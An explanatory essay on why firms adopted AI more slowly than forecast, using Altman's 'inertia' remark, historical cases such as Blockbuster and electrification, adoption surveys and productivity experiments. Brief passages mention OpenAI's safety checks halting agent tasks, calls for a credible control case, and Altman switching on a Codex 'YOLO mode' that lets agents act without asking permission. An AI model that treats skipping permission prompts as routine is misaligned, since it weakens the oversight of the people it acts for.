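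On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, possibly the first time a leading laboratory had held back its own model for such a reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later. The two-week training pause that summer had covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

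The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, five days after the Senra episode. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for a release. Astra went on public sale within days. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that the company had lost "a certain number of weeks".

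What happened over a few weeks in 2026 cannot explain why software companies kept their customers after 2023. One laboratory's caution also doesn't necessarily keep AI from customers, because they can buy from a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that just before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model in April and released a safer version in June.

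Safeguards can slow adoption even after a release, though. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and warned other users that its safety checks might pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A company would have to hand over such tasks to reorganise around agents. If one is halted overnight, a manager has a reason besides habit to keep the old process.

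Longer delays may follow. In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it, and by December he wanted limits on the speed of self-improvement. If governments or laboratories adopt such limits, capability forecasts could start to be wrong because people decided to wait.

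## Why do people and firms change slowly when a technology is ready?

Altman explained his mistake by saying that changing people's behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". Senra had just brought up Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, who according to The AI Corner had watched customers ignore software that solved their exact problem. Altman replied by recalling the customers who stuck with Blockbuster when he used to drive past one of its shops on the way to school, The Next Web reports. Habit partly explains why they stayed, but many also had good reasons to.

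### Blockbuster and Netflix

Netflix opened its website in 1998 and began selling monthly subscriptions in September 1999. By February 2000, it was advertising unlimited rentals for $19.95 a month, with no due dates or late fees (Netflix, 2000). Altman turned sixteen in 2001, so his memory probably dates from the next couple of years. At the end of 2002, Netflix had 857,000 subscribers, equivalent to less than 1% of American households.

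Blockbuster peaked in 2004. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2005), lists about 9,100 shops and $6.1 billion in revenue for that year. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010, eleven years after Netflix began selling subscriptions. By then Netflix had 20 million subscribers, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2011), and many of them were streaming films.

Many people stayed with Blockbuster because Netflix sent only DVDs, which they could not play. Netflix's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2004) puts the share of American television households with a stand-alone DVD player at 49% at the end of 2003, though some of the others could use a computer or games console. The subscription also suited people who watched a lot of films and planned ahead. People who rented one film a month paid less at the shop and could choose the film on the evening they watched it.

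Slow postal delivery also put people off subscribing to Netflix. According to the company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2004, about 9% of households in the San Francisco Bay Area subscribed at the end of that year, compared with 2.3% in the rest of the country. Bay Area subscribers had generally received one-day delivery from the start. The area was also richer and keener on new technology than most places, so delivery probably explains only part of the gap. But even there, about nine in ten households did not subscribe after five years, which gives some support to Altman's remark.

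Blockbuster also gave its customers less reason to leave. In 2004 it launched its own postal service and a monthly pass for its shops, which had more than 2.1 million subscribers by the end of the year, compared with Netflix's 2.6 million. Blockbuster then dropped late fees, at an expected cost of $250 million, according to GlobeSt's *Blockbuster's Busy Year Ahead* (2005). GlobeSt's *Blockbuster's Q1 Bust* (2005) reports that the lost fees cut rental revenue by 12.6% in the first quarter of 2005, though customers made up for the loss by renting more often.

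An established software company can add AI to the product it already sells. Its customers then start using AI without changing supplier, and the software market looks unchanged. Altman judged the speed of change partly by how few software companies had lost their customers, so he may have missed some of this adoption.

Postal DVDs were only one cause of Blockbuster's collapse. In 2004 Americans spent about $16 billion on buying films and $8 billion on renting them, because studios had made DVDs cheap enough to own. S&P Global Ratings' *Blockbuster Inc. Ratings Lowered; Outlook Negative* attributes a cut in the company's credit rating partly to lost late fees, heavy debt and a declining rental market. Blockbuster then faced rental kiosks, streaming and a recession.

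### Habits, costs, contracts and liability

Habits are hardest to change when the new way is difficult to try. Legal Evolution's *Fast versus slow innovations* (2017) uses an essay by the surgeon Atul Gawande to compare two advances in nineteenth-century surgery. Ether, which spared patients the pain of an operation, spread quickly. Joseph Lister's antiseptic methods took a generation to spread, although they saved lives. A surgeon who wanted to try them had to wash his hands, sterilise his instruments, throw away his sponges and change his gown and gloves every time.

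Asking ChatGPT a question is more like using ether, while letting an AI agent handle a company's invoices is more like adopting Lister's methods. Someone must connect the agent to the accounts, decide what it may pay and check its work for months.

Even a small effort can put people off using a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Users generally had to pick such a model themselves. When GPT-5 began choosing for them in August 2025, use rose dramatically. Limits on free accounts had probably also kept use low, but the increase suggests that many people would use a better tool if they did not have to select it themselves.

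Even people who are eager to change may find that switching costs too much. Suppose a new system would save an accounting firm $20,000 a year, but moving its records and retraining its staff would cost $50,000. The firm would need two and a half years to get its money back. If it expects a much better system next year, it may be wise to wait, so rapid progress in AI can delay adoption. The price of the tools matters too, and Gizmodo counts steep costs among the obstacles facing AI companies.

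Contracts and internal approvals delay even firms that want to switch, however good the new model is. If a supplier's customers are on three-year contracts that end at evenly spread dates, only a third of them can leave in the first year after a better product appears, and the average wait is eighteen months. A large firm may then need approval from its security, privacy and finance departments. A security council that meets once a year, like the one Altman described at Sequoia, could alone add up to a year.

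Legal liability can hold back even people who like a technology and use it every day. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American doctors. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A doctor who follows a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis can face a malpractice claim. Narayanan and Kapoor list this risk, along with professional codes and the regulation of medical devices, among the things that keep doctors from handing over decisions. Such caution is a sensible response to being liable for mistakes, and calling it "inertia" wrongly suggests laziness.

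There are some changes that no single buyer can make. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They think nobody can predict when an institution like this will reform, although individual habits change slowly but predictably.

### Redesigning the work

"The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known historical study of such delays. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers were spreading through offices with little sign of higher productivity. David showed that something similar had happened with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half,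 and the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s.

Factory layout was part of the reason. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but left the work as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one storey, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to scrap it. Between the 1910s and the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points. David attributed around half of that rise to the spread of these smaller motors.

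An insurance clerk who pastes letters into a chatbot is using AI the way early electrified factories used a large motor to drive the old shafts. If writing letters takes a fifth of the time needed to settle a claim, a chatbot that writes them instantly can shorten the process by a fifth at most. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find AI speeding up parts of the work that were not bottlenecks. To gain more, the insurer would have to change who approves a claim and what evidence they need.

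AI adoption won't necessarily take David's forty years, though. Factory buildings last for decades, and an insurer can rewrite its procedures much faster than a manufacturer could put up a new plant.

Redesign also makes progress hard to see in economic statistics, as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year working out how to use a new technology. The firm sells 10% less, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten people have produced a valuable new way of working, but the statistics mostly exclude it because nobody sells it. Later, all 100 employees use the new method and output rises to 20% above its original level. The statistics now overstate the improvement because they leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. On a graph, measured productivity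 dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 if official statistics had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred that investment from companies' stock-market value, so the figure depends on investors having valued it correctly. If they are right, weak productivity figures don't prove that firms are ignoring AI, because measured productivity can also be low when firms have bought the tools and are working hard to use them.

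### How a good forecaster can miss by years

Researchers often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

share = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The share is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t. Half of them have adopted it at time t0, and k sets the speed. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(share/(1 − share)) = k(t − t0)

The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of adopters per non-adopter. It is 1/9 when the share is 10% and 9 when it is 90%. Its logarithm rises by k each year, so going from 10% to 90% takes (ln 9 − ln(1/9))/k years, or about 4.4/k. That is 4.4 years if k = 1 and 8.8 years if k = 0.5.

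DVD players show how hard it is to estimate k, the growth rate in a logistic adoption curve. According to the estimate in Netflix's filings, the share of television households with a DVD player rose from 49% to 64% during 2004, which gives a k of about 0.62 and about seven years to go from 10% to 90%. Blockbuster's filing used another firm's estimate, a rise from 52.6% to 65.4%, which gives a k of 0.53 and more than eight years. The two adoption times differ by over a year, even though analysts were counting a product that was already in half of all homes.

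Early in a technology's life, the error can be much larger. Suppose 1% of eventual users have adopted a new tool. A year later, the share will be 2.7% if k = 1 and 1.6% if k = 0.5. A survey could easily miss that difference, but half of the eventual users will have adopted the tool after 4.6 years in the first case and 9.2 years in the second. Knowing more about the tool helps only a little, since k also depends on things like contracts, laws and the age of customers' existing software. In 2023 Altman knew GPT-4 better than almost anyone, but his timeline for the software business could still be off by years.

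Narayanan and Kapoor also cite "What 2026 Looks Like", which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". But his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction, as he later conceded to one of the two.

The curve also gives sceptics reason for caution, because a slow start does not mean that the rest will be slow. With k = 1, the share goes from 27% to 73% in the two years around the midpoint. The formula assumes that k stays constant and that no better technology comes along. DVD rental by mail never reached most American homes, because streaming replaced it first.

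### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, sixteen months before Altman's remark, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would be adopted slowly. By "normal" they meant that people can and should stay in control of AI as a tool, and that its largest effects on the economy and society would take decades. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so the word did not imply that AI was unimportant.

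Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into invention, innovation and diffusion, and expect each stage to move at its own speed. Jotwell, a website of reviews by legal scholars, illustrates the stages with law firms. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use it is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that diffusion "is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

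They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but that does not show how much they use it or for what. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, reports that 40% of adults used AI, but that people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In their later guide, they said that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, because they expected slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Altman told Senra something very close to this. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* had already described the same gap in June 2025. It said that only chief executives' statements and investment pointed to a short timeline, while economic data and business adoption did not.

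Altman agrees with only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He expects AI to surpass the smartest people soon, whereas they consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. His evidence is also far from enough to confirm their prediction. Software companies mostly kept their customers for three years, which could happen at the start of a change that takes eight years or one that takes forty.

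In September 2025 they also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. METR's findings at Anthropic make "nowhere close" hard to defend, though they do not show that AI can do this without people. They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. But their main argument is that the remaining obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design would not remove them.

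Critics have objected to the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with what came before. The logic is sound, since any S-shaped curve starts slowly, whatever the technology. A version of the reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that adoption can be slow where safety is at stake and that good test scores don't guarantee a useful tool. But to show that AI will spread faster than electricity did, critics must explain how it gets past the obstacles that held electricity back.

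### Why AI might spread faster

One advantage AI has is that people already own the equipment. Factories had to buy motors before they could use electricity, and Netflix's customers needed DVD players, but anyone with a phone or a laptop can use ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They dismiss the statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, arguing that these were curious early adopters and that the number had only doubled a year later. But growth continued, and by August 2026 OpenAI was reaching 900 million people a week, according to The AI Corner. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

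Unlike electric motors, AI can help with its own installation. An agent can read a company's old code, transfer its records and write instructions for the staff. This lowers the cost of switching and might speed up the redesign of the work. Installation still needed people in 2025, when OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Agents have improved a great deal since, but they cannot end a contract early or take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. If a firm must wait eighteen months for its contract to end and then spend six months moving to a new system, an agent that does the move in a week cuts the total delay by only about a quarter.

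New companies offer the most promising route to faster change because they can design their work around AI from the start. Similarly, David found that fast-growing industries had more scope to electrify early because they were building new factories. If new firms take customers from old ones quickly enough, an industry can change even if most established companies never do.

But a new firm still has to win those customers, and Altman complained that customers "keep buying from the same company". New firms should displace old ones fastest where customers can leave at any time and the newcomer needs no licence, as with many consumer apps. A new insurer or hospital must satisfy regulators before it can take any customers, however well it uses AI. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises forecasts that treat AGI as a solvent for human institutions of this kind. Agents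 might help a new insurer write its licence application in a day, but the regulator would still decide how long to spend reviewing it.

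## How quickly is AI being adopted?

By late 2026, AI had spread faster than the internet or the smartphone had at the same age. But it did only a small share of most people's work, and few companies had changed much because of it.

"Adoption" can mean trying AI, using it regularly, using it for a large share of one's work, or producing more because of it. A bookkeeper who asks ChatGPT one question about tax has tried AI. If she drafts her emails with it every morning, she is a regular user, though it may help with only half an hour of her day's work. Her firm's output changes only if someone uses the time she saves to do more work, such as taking on more clients.

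The table gives a recent figure for each. Most come from *Artificial Intelligence*, a page where the polling company Gallup reports results from its surveys of randomly selected American employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

| Kind of adoption | Latest figure | Date | Who answered | What counted |
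|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying AI | 53% | August 2026 | US employees (Gallup) | Using AI at work at least a few times a year |
| Regular use | 32%, including 16% who use it daily | August 2026 | US employees (Gallup) | Using AI at work at least a few times a week |
| Share of work | 1.5 hours a week on average | Published February 2026 | Executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | The executives' own use |
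| Change in how work is organised | 14% | May 2026 | US employees whose organisation has adopted AI (Gallup) | Strongly agreeing that AI has transformed how work gets done there |
| Change in employment or productivity | About one in ten | Published February 2026 | Executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | Reporting any effect at their own firm over three years |

Daily use of AI at work is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 45% of American employees used AI at work in August 2025 and 10% used it daily. Daily users rose from 22% of all users then to 30% a year later.

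### How many people use it

OpenAI and Google publish worldwide user counts that include use at home. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its weekly users at 1.2 billion on 29 September. A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, said its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. Adding the two figures would count many people twice. Google's monthly count also includes people who open the app only once a month.

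OpenAI had already missed its own target for ChatGPT's growth when Altman told Senra that everyone had been too ambitious. The Information reported in late July that ChatGPT had just under a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had planned to reach a billion. CTV News mentions stronger competition from rivals, so some of the users OpenAI had expected were probably using another company's AI.

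Few of OpenAI's users give its products whole tasks to do. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that just over 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work and Codex, about 3% of all weekly users.

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers, the internet or smartphones. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. They put internet use at about 30% three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computer use at about 20% three years after IBM launched its personal computer. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, almost four years after the first iPhone went on sale.

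The comparison somewhat favors AI, because buying a phone is a much bigger commitment than typing a question into a free website. America is also ahead of most countries. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, cites research in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36% in Britain and lower shares in France, Germany and Italy.

### How many firms use it

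Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses. It asks each business whether it used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used it to write adverts could reasonably answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the broader wording raised the result from about 10% to about 18% almost at once. Joining the two series would therefore show a boom that never happened. The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence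 or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Businesses seem to have understood the new question, since the share saying yes went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

Other surveys give far higher figures for firms. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025 that put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. The Census Bureau's 18% is a share of firms, so a ten-person landscaping company counts as much as a bank with 40,000 employees. The 41% is the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's 78% weights firms by headcount, so if the bank's executive says it uses AI somewhere, all 40,000 employees count towards the total. Weighting by headcount raises the figure because big firms use AI more. According to Willison, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it by October 2026,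 compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

In September 2026, 55.9% of businesses in the payments company Ramp's data paid for an AI product, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) calls this "more than half of all businesses", but the sample consists of Ramp's customers, and a payment does not show that anyone used the product.

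The Census series is the best guide to speed because its sample represents the whole country. Fitting a logistic curve to the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% before the latest rewording of the question gives a growth rate, k, of about 0.5 a year, close to that of DVD players in 2004. If every firm will eventually use AI, half will be using it by about the end of 2028 at that rate. Answers to the older question give almost the same k for 2023 to 2025. AI systems became far more capable over that period, but firms did not start using them noticeably faster, which is roughly what Altman conceded.

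Businesses also overestimated at first how quickly they would adopt AI. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. Their forecasts were nearly exact by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% did.

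### How much of the work it does

Most firms that use AI use little of it. According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the top 1% of American businesses by AI spending spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, more than 600 times as much as the typical company. The typical company therefore spent at most about $12 per employee that month, and the top 10% spent only about $650.

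People also still seem to direct most of the work. Stevens (2026) reasoned in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that agents running around the clock would spread AI use more evenly over the week. But AI use falls sharply at weekends, as businesses' card spending does, and the weekend share has not grown. This test would miss an unsupervised customer-service agent that gets few queries on Sundays because its customers are off work. Still, the weekend drop makes it unlikely that companies have many agents working independently of anyone's office hours.

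Scientists use AI more often than most workers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million interactions with Gemini and a survey of scientists. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, three times the share of American employees. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, and put most of that time into more research.

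Yet the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI can suggest a hundred molecules in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make and test them, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with that work. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) emphasises that scientists spend some of the time they save checking what AI produces.

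Usage logs show what scientists use AI for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up about a third of requests to question, check or revise the answer. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Logs like these are more reliable than people's memories of how they used AI, but they leave out work done without AI, so they can't be used to calculate AI's share of all work.

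### What experiments found about productivity

The scientists estimated their own savings, and people can be badly wrong about this. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

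METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both margins of error included zero. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, which removed some of the work where AI helped most.

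Larger studies found clearer benefits. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave an AI assistant to a random selection of almost 4,900 programmers. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. It helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour, though new workers gained most and the most experienced gained little. Both studies tested tools much weaker than those of 2026.

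A trial across 66 firms shows how such gains can fail to change a company. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues followed 7,137 office workers, a randomly chosen group of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of their tasks. Employees can answer email faster on their own, but to cancel a weekly meeting or combine two jobs, they need their colleagues and managers to change too.

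None of this had produced an obvious jump in national productivity statistics by the third quarter of 2026. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Such figures can rule out an enormous effect across the economy, but they cannot detect one as small as executives expect. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

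A jump would not have proved that AI was making workers more productive either. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, partly because companies were building many data centres. Building a data centre adds to national output whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. Conversely, the hidden investment that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described could be holding measured productivity down for now.

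AI has also had little reported effect on employment. The Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said it had caused no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

### Is AI just not useful enough?

Jez Corden argues in Windows Central that inertia is an excuse for slow adoption. He says AI makes too many mistakes for anything except low-stakes work, where it does not save enough to justify the cost. He also thinks companies that buy more AI are mostly raising their bills, because even if they produce more, they have a limited number of customers.

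If he is right, people who try AI should gradually stop using it, and firms should stop paying for it, once the novelty wears off. Careful experiments should also find little benefit for people willing to use it. If habit is the main obstacle, most people who start using AI should keep using it, while others who do similar work don't start.

The evidence on retention mostly goes against Corden. Gallup's surveys do not follow the same people over time, but they show a rising proportion of daily users, which would be surprising if people who tried AI out of curiosity were losing interest. Businesses have also become more likely to keep paying for AI. The 2025 edition of Benaich's State of AI Report, using Ramp's data, found that about 80% of the businesses that began paying in 2024 were still paying a year later, compared with about half of those that began in 2022.

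However, people can keep using a tool that isn't helping them. Most of the programmers in METR's first experiment kept using the AI tool afterwards, even though it had slowed them down. Retention therefore shows that users find AI worthwhile, but only experiments can show whether they are right.

Repeat spending is a tougher test of adoption because someone has to approve the bill. Kharazian (2026), who also works with Ramp's data, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that business spending on AI reached a new peak in October 2026. But it rose only 1.65% from September, or about 22% a year at that pace, which is slow for a technology that is said to be transforming business. Part of the reason is that cheaper models are pushing spending down, as Kharazian (2026) notes in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*. Companies may therefore be using considerably more AI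 for only slightly more money.

Corden has a better case on financial returns. Benaich cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but only 37% attributed any positive effect on profits to it. The answers about profits were managers' impressions, which may be no more accurate than the programmers'.

The pattern of use across industries partly supports both men. Gallup found that 44% of technology workers used AI daily in August 2026, followed by 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, the figure ranged from 8% to 17%. Much of this gap reflects usefulness, because a nurse or a builder has less work that a language model can do. But employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree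 that it had transformed how work gets done. Habits and leadership could explain this, but managers could also be keenest on AI in departments where it works well, and the survey doesn't show which came first.

The experiments found real gains in programming and customer support, so Corden is wrong about many of the people who already use AI, though he is probably right about much of the work that AI has not reached. Inertia best explains why employees save hours while their firms go on working as before. The strongest evidence for this is the trial across 66 firms, where the tool saved time but the work around it didn't change.

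### Why programming was different

Programmers took up AI quickly, even though they can be very attached to the tools they already use and many work for the same cautious companies as everyone else. This makes them a good test of how much habit slows the adoption of a tool that works. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about half of the professionals said they used AI tools every day, though more of them distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it.

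Adoption of AI agents followed in 2026. OpenAI said that spring that Codex had over 2 million weekly users, a fivefold increase. By September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million, although that figure includes people using them for office work other than coding. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp found that among AI users in the second quarter of 2026, those who used it for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains.

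This supports Corden up to a point. Programmers stopped typing their own code fairly quickly, which suggests that habit can't hold back a really useful tool for years. At OpenAI, too, heavy use came as agents grew more successful at harder tasks, so better tools would probably find users elsewhere.

But programming also had unusually few of the obstacles that slow adoption in other fields. A programmer can install an agent in minutes, try it on a small job and undo the result. Automated tests catch many of its mistakes before a customer sees them, while a claims handler has no such check on her settlements. Because the tools were both at their best and easiest to adopt in programming, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart there. Programming does show that people will change long-standing habits within a year or two when both conditions hold.

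### Have software companies lost their customers?

Altman had expected this rapid change in how people write software to open up the software business. Some companies did lose customers to AI, especially those selling something a chatbot could provide. Chegg, which sells homework help by subscription, had 3.2 million subscribers in the first quarter of 2025, 31% fewer than a year before. It blamed chatbots and the AI answers in Google's search results.

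New companies that make tools for programmers also grew quickly. Cursor, an AI code editor whose maker was founded in 2022, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025. It competes directly with Microsoft but is built on the code of Microsoft's free editor, so programmers could bring their settings with them, which made switching easy.

The big suppliers of business software kept nearly all their customers, at least until the start of 2026. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, reported losing about 8% of its business to cancellations in the year to January 2025, the same as the year before. ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' internal requests and repairs, reported a renewal rate of about 98% at the end of 2025. Shopify increased its revenue by about 30% in 2025, while its chief executive was predicting that every business would soon be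 open to competitors.

The payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a customer leaving its software suppliers. In 2024 it said it was dropping Salesforce and Workday, a supplier of personnel software, with the help of AI. Its chief executive later explained that Klarna had not replaced them with a language model. It had brought much of its data together in its own systems and still bought software from other suppliers.

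These renewal figures come from before agents became widely useful, and multi-year contracts would delay any losses. A customer may also cut the number of employee accounts long before it leaves. In February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released AI tools for legal and other office work, evidently because investors expected sales to suffer. But share prices only reflect what investors expect to happen to sales, and Altman had expected much the same in 2023.

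AI companies may be among the easiest suppliers for businesses to leave. A firm that uses a model through a few lines of code can often replace it in days. Kharazian expects cheap, capable models, including some designed for particular business uses, to threaten the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to companies.

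## What does Altman mean by an "iPhone moment" for AI?

Shortly after blaming inertia for slow adoption, Altman also blamed AI companies, including his own. He told Senra that AI reminded him of "smartphones before the iPhone", according to The AI Corner. Around 2003 he had carried a Palm Treo, a phone with a small keyboard, email and a calendar. He said most of the iPhone's technology already existed. Multi-touch, which lets a screen follow several fingers at once, was missing, but the bigger gap was the product ideas Apple developed for its 2007 phone.

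He thought AI also had the necessary parts but had not yet had its moment of "completely changing how someone interfaces with technology". The Next Web quotes him as saying, "I think this is mostly a product failure." People still switch between programs and move information between them by hand. Altman wants to tell an agent what result he needs and have it operate the programs for him.

### Altman's inbox

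Altman used himself as an example. He had used computers the same way for twenty years, and he told Senra that nothing else about himself felt so "psychologically inconsistent". He pastes text from one messaging app into another, keeps to-do lists and scrolls through his inbox for the email that will be least painful to answer. Codex could do much of this for him, but part of him still thinks of these chores as "what it means to work".

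He described the puzzle with a term from economics, "revealed preference". Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, economists have often inferred what people want from what they choose, because what people say can mislead. Altman says he dislikes sorting email, and believes it, yet he keeps doing it by hand when he has a faster way. In Sina's translation, he says this makes no sense unless he secretly likes it or gets some satisfaction from it.

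It could also make sense if using an agent takes more effort than it saves. Suppose a reply takes two minutes to write by hand. Codex might draft it in five seconds, but if Altman needs a minute to explain what he wants and another minute and a half to check the draft, he has lost time. He is sure that Codex would be faster, but the programmers in METR's first experiment were just as sure that their AI tools had sped them up, when the tools had slowed them down.

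He had also already tried handing the job to an agent. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* describes an earlier interview about a Codex setting that the team called YOLO mode, which lets agents work in the background without asking permission at every step. Altman had been certain he would never turn it on, but the requests annoyed him so he gave in after a few hours, and the agent then handled email and messages. If he was doing most of this by hand again by August, he had been willing to try something new but hadn't found the tool good enough to keep using. That would support his complaint about the product better than his theory about his own mind.

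### Is it the product or the habit?

When Senra asked what would make him use Codex more, Altman said he didn't know. He said ingrained habits might only ever change gradually, and that OpenAI also had to build products that made the move more natural. People were "straddling these two worlds", the old way of using a computer and the new one, without knowing when to use which. AI companies can improve their products, but if the obstacle is habit, they can do little but wait.

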